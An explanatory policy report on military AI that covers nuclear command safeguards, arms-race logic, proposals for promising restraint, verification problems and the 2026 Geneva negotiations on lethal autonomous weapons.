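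In 2026, Kimball proposed that AI used for early warning remain physically disconnected from launch authority, and that command systems contain "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets and have states report regularly on the AI tools they use to a standing group of experts. A physical gap would prevent a software fault from firing a missile, but it would not stop a president from acting on a false warning. The ban on choosing targets addresses that danger more directly, because it limits what software may present to a leader.

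Verification is the main obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily establish which programs a command centre runs or whether staff will install another tomorrow. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends that states manage the risk through self-imposed limits. It also identifies useful roles for AI in planning, predictive maintenance and keeping weapons safe and secure, which a ban on all nuclear AI would rule out.

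States can unilaterally conduct fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI weakens assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She wants reviewers to examine the intelligence, cyber and targeting software that influences what leaders believe, as well as the launch system.

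Even a thorough review can go out of date. If nuclear staff adopted a new model every month, a review every five years would examine one model in sixty. Reviewers would have to test each new model before staff relied on it, or the state would have to replace its models much less often. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt technology slowly enough that agreements reached now will stay relevant for years. This is more plausible for nuclear commands, which have good reason to be cautious, than for the rest of the Pentagon under its 30-day rule.

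## Arms racing and attempts to agree limits

A state that arms to protect itself can end up less safe. Its rivals cannot be sure what the new weapons are for, so they arm too, and everyone has spent money to face a greater threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attackers have the advantage and when weapons for attack and defence look alike. Military AI often meets the second condition, because a model that finds launchers before they fire on a city can also find them for a first strike.

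An arms race is a build-up in which rivals acquire weapons unusually fast because of each other. How it develops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one state adds 10 units of weapons, and each side then answers every increase with one 80% as large. The increases shrink, and the two sides together add 50 units. If each answer is 120% as large, the increases grow until one side runs out of money.

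By this definition, Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race in drones, though a wartime one. Jamming led to onboard guidance, and interceptor drones led to jet-powered Shaheds. The United States began its Replicator programme to offset China's larger numbers, but there is less public evidence of how China reacted.

The evidence is weakest for the most capable general-purpose models. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. American companies also compete for customers, which would push them to hurry even if China did nothing. But a rival state may not distinguish this commercial competition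 from an American government effort. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, which found that they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### For and against racing

The main argument for racing is that a rival's lead could become permanent. AI can help build better AI, so a lead of a few months might keep growing. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" follows the same reasoning.

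Rendall and colleagues object that a state can lose a race it helped to start, that fear of a shifting balance of power can cause a war, and that people who rush may lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. They also report doubts about how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to end any advantage soon.

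A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a state that falls behind loses 50 units. If both sides race, each has an even chance of falling behind, an average loss of 25, and their haste creates some risk of a disaster in which each loses 100. If the state holds back while its rival races, it falls behind for certain, but the rival has time to be careful. Racing is then better only if the risk of disaster is below 25%. If the rival is not racing, racing adds danger without preventing any loss. The American case for racing is therefore much weaker if Rendall and colleagues are right about China.

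### The claim that rivals would sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would not let anyone win such a race. They named the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed. Their argument has three steps:

1. A state close to dominance in AI would threaten its rivals' survival.
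2. Its rivals could see this coming and sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.
3. Since every state knows this, none will make an aggressive bid for dominance.

The second step is the most doubtful. No instrument can detect that a model is a month away from giving its owner dominance, as radar can detect a missile launch. A rival that underestimates the project will act too late, and one that overestimates it may start a war over an ordinary training run. Sabotage may also only delay the project, because engineers can keep copies of a model elsewhere and rebuild.

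Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's own territory, so the threat to do it is hard to believe. Hacking is less likely to start a war but also less likely to stop a well-protected project. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to come before an attack, which makes it closer to preventive war than to deterrence. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks at the high end.

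### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest propose that the United States try instead to reassure its rivals of its "restraint", meaning a decision not to threaten other states' survival even if AI made it easy. A promise alone would not be enough, so they look for costly signals, which an aggressive state would be unwilling to send, and for "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on another state's survival very difficult or impossible. Their nearer-term options include diplomacy, instructions in AI models to respect other states' sovereignty, hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and changes to war powers. Other options, such as systems that degrade automatically, depend on technology that does not exist yet.

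They warn that a penalty that looks large today could look trivial to a state that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful, and that a new president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Restraint works better if the rival is unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's government. The combined risk is 10%. If American promises halve the last figure, the risk falls to 5%, which might be too low to prompt a preventive attack. A reputation for restraint makes such promises more believable. Patell and Guest's paper is dated 23 February 2026. Five days later, the United States and Israel began the campaign that killed Iran's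 supreme leader, which has probably made the paper's proposal harder to carry out.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

Arms control has worked best with objects that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable way to measure what an AI model will do. Even nuclear arms control is in decline. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

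AI is also harder to limit because it is software, which anyone can copy, and because the same model may have civilian and military uses. A ban on recognition models would affect farms and hospitals. A software update may also remove a drone's need for a pilot's approval without leaving a visible trace.

| What a rule limits | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical weapons | Numbers of missiles, ships and large drones | The software inside, and small drones built from civilian parts |
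| Deployments | Where forces keep their weapons | Whether a weapon is in automatic mode |
| Computing power | Large data centres, chip sales and electricity use | What the computers are doing |
| Procedures | Written rules, training and test records | What units do in combat |
| Autonomy or a model's abilities | Demonstrations that the owner arranges | An update after the inspectors leave |

Limits on computing power could slow the training of the largest models, which needs data centres too big to hide easily. Such limits would do little to restrict drones, which need only cheap guidance modules.

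Captured weapons can provide better evidence than inspections, as they did when Russian V2U drones were found without modems. A rule that every attack drone must have a working radio link would therefore be easier to check than a ban on autonomy. But armies use onboard guidance because jammers cut that link, so they would be reluctant to accept a rule requiring drones to abandon an attack when the link fails.

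States can also try confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. For example, they could announce exercises with autonomous weapons or explain their rules for using the weapons. Such measures require less trust than a treaty, but a state can stop them at any time.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties, now 128, agreed in 2013 to take up the subject. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles.

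In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. By September 2026, 76 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They included 70 of the convention's parties, a small majority.

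The draft would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the experts agreed on a text on 5 September. The text defined the weapons as "capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target" without consulting a person, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, and the group's Irish-led proposal was for 25 days of talks in 2027.

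The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Delegates therefore continued in informal, closed meetings. The majority's proposal then shrank (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
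| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates announced a deal on the last version of the mandate at 4.30 a.m. (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether it is binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). Thöni told AFP that he expects the work to establish which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'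 pact*, 2026). Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the fight over it suggests, because Russia could also have vetoed a negotiated text. Dropping the protocol matters more, because a state can now help write strict rules and then insist that they bind nobody.

### What the main governments want

According to Jurist, Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia is also fighting a war in which it has probably used an autonomous weapon, so it has an interest in avoiding new limits.

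The United States wants voluntary guidelines that leave each state to apply the law of armed conflict itself, and it proposed five more years of talks about them. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had at least worked towards a consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules. In earlier sessions, it argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

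China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, but one on its terms may restrict it little. In a 2022 working paper, it defined unacceptable weapons narrowly: among other things, a weapon must be impossible to stop and must learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A V2U without a modem meets the first condition but probably not the second.

Most other governments say the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of them softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. France and Germany had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate, but at the conference France proposed a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" instead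 of a binding protocol. Britain thinks existing law is sufficient.

Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon, as those who rely on it point out. But it does not specify how long a weapon may search without supervision or how large an area it may cover. New rules could set these limits, which officers could follow more easily than a general duty to take care.

### Votes, summits and the Manchester Compact

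The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, so Russia cannot block it alone. It has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and held consultations in New York in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in its disarmament committee to declare themselves ready to launch negotiations. That figure overstates support for a treaty, since the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states at the Geneva conference that supported binding rules or were open to them.

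There is a precedent for moving a treaty to the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

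A separate series of summits covers the responsible use of military AI in general, including software that only suggests targets or other options to a person who decides. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its text, and neither the United States nor China did. Support fell even though the texts are not legally binding.

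Britain has proposed another voluntary approach. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. None of these topics is specifically military, and Britain had just resisted binding rules on the weapons for which human control matters most. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so even a weak text would reach the governments whose consent is hardest to get.

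### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey described six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, in which the machine advised a person, acted under human control or acted alone. Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. In all nine countries, support was lowest for fully autonomous killing.

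Opposition to machines that kill by themselves did not extend to military AI in general. People who thought AI was beneficial were the most likely to support its military uses, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed to keep up. Public opinion therefore gives governments more reason to ban autonomous killing than to restrict software that recommends targets, although that software may already affect more strikes. The survey took place before the war with Iran, which may have changed some people's views.

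### Rules without the major powers

The CCW last banned a weapon in 1995, when it outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. It was narrow, and no army depended on such lasers.

None of the three joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but it still had a large effect. More than 160 states gave up the weapon, legal trade in it almost ended, and the United States stopped using it almost entirely for many years. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions worked less well where it mattered most, because Russia, Ukraine and the United States stayed out, and the United States sent the weapons to Ukraine in 2023. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

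These cases suggest that a ban can restrain states that have not joined it if the weapon is easy to recognise and armies can manage without it. Autonomous weapons are hard to recognise, and the war in Ukraine has made onboard guidance valuable because it counters jamming. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the best chance of success. It would match public opinion and let navies keep their defensive guns, whereas a general ban on autonomy would require armies to give up onboard guidance.

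A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States could still discourage companies from selling them and complicate the two countries' joint operations with allies that had signed. But its members might leave if threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine. They then had to make or buy mines, whereas a state that left a ban on autonomous weapons might need only a software update to start using them.
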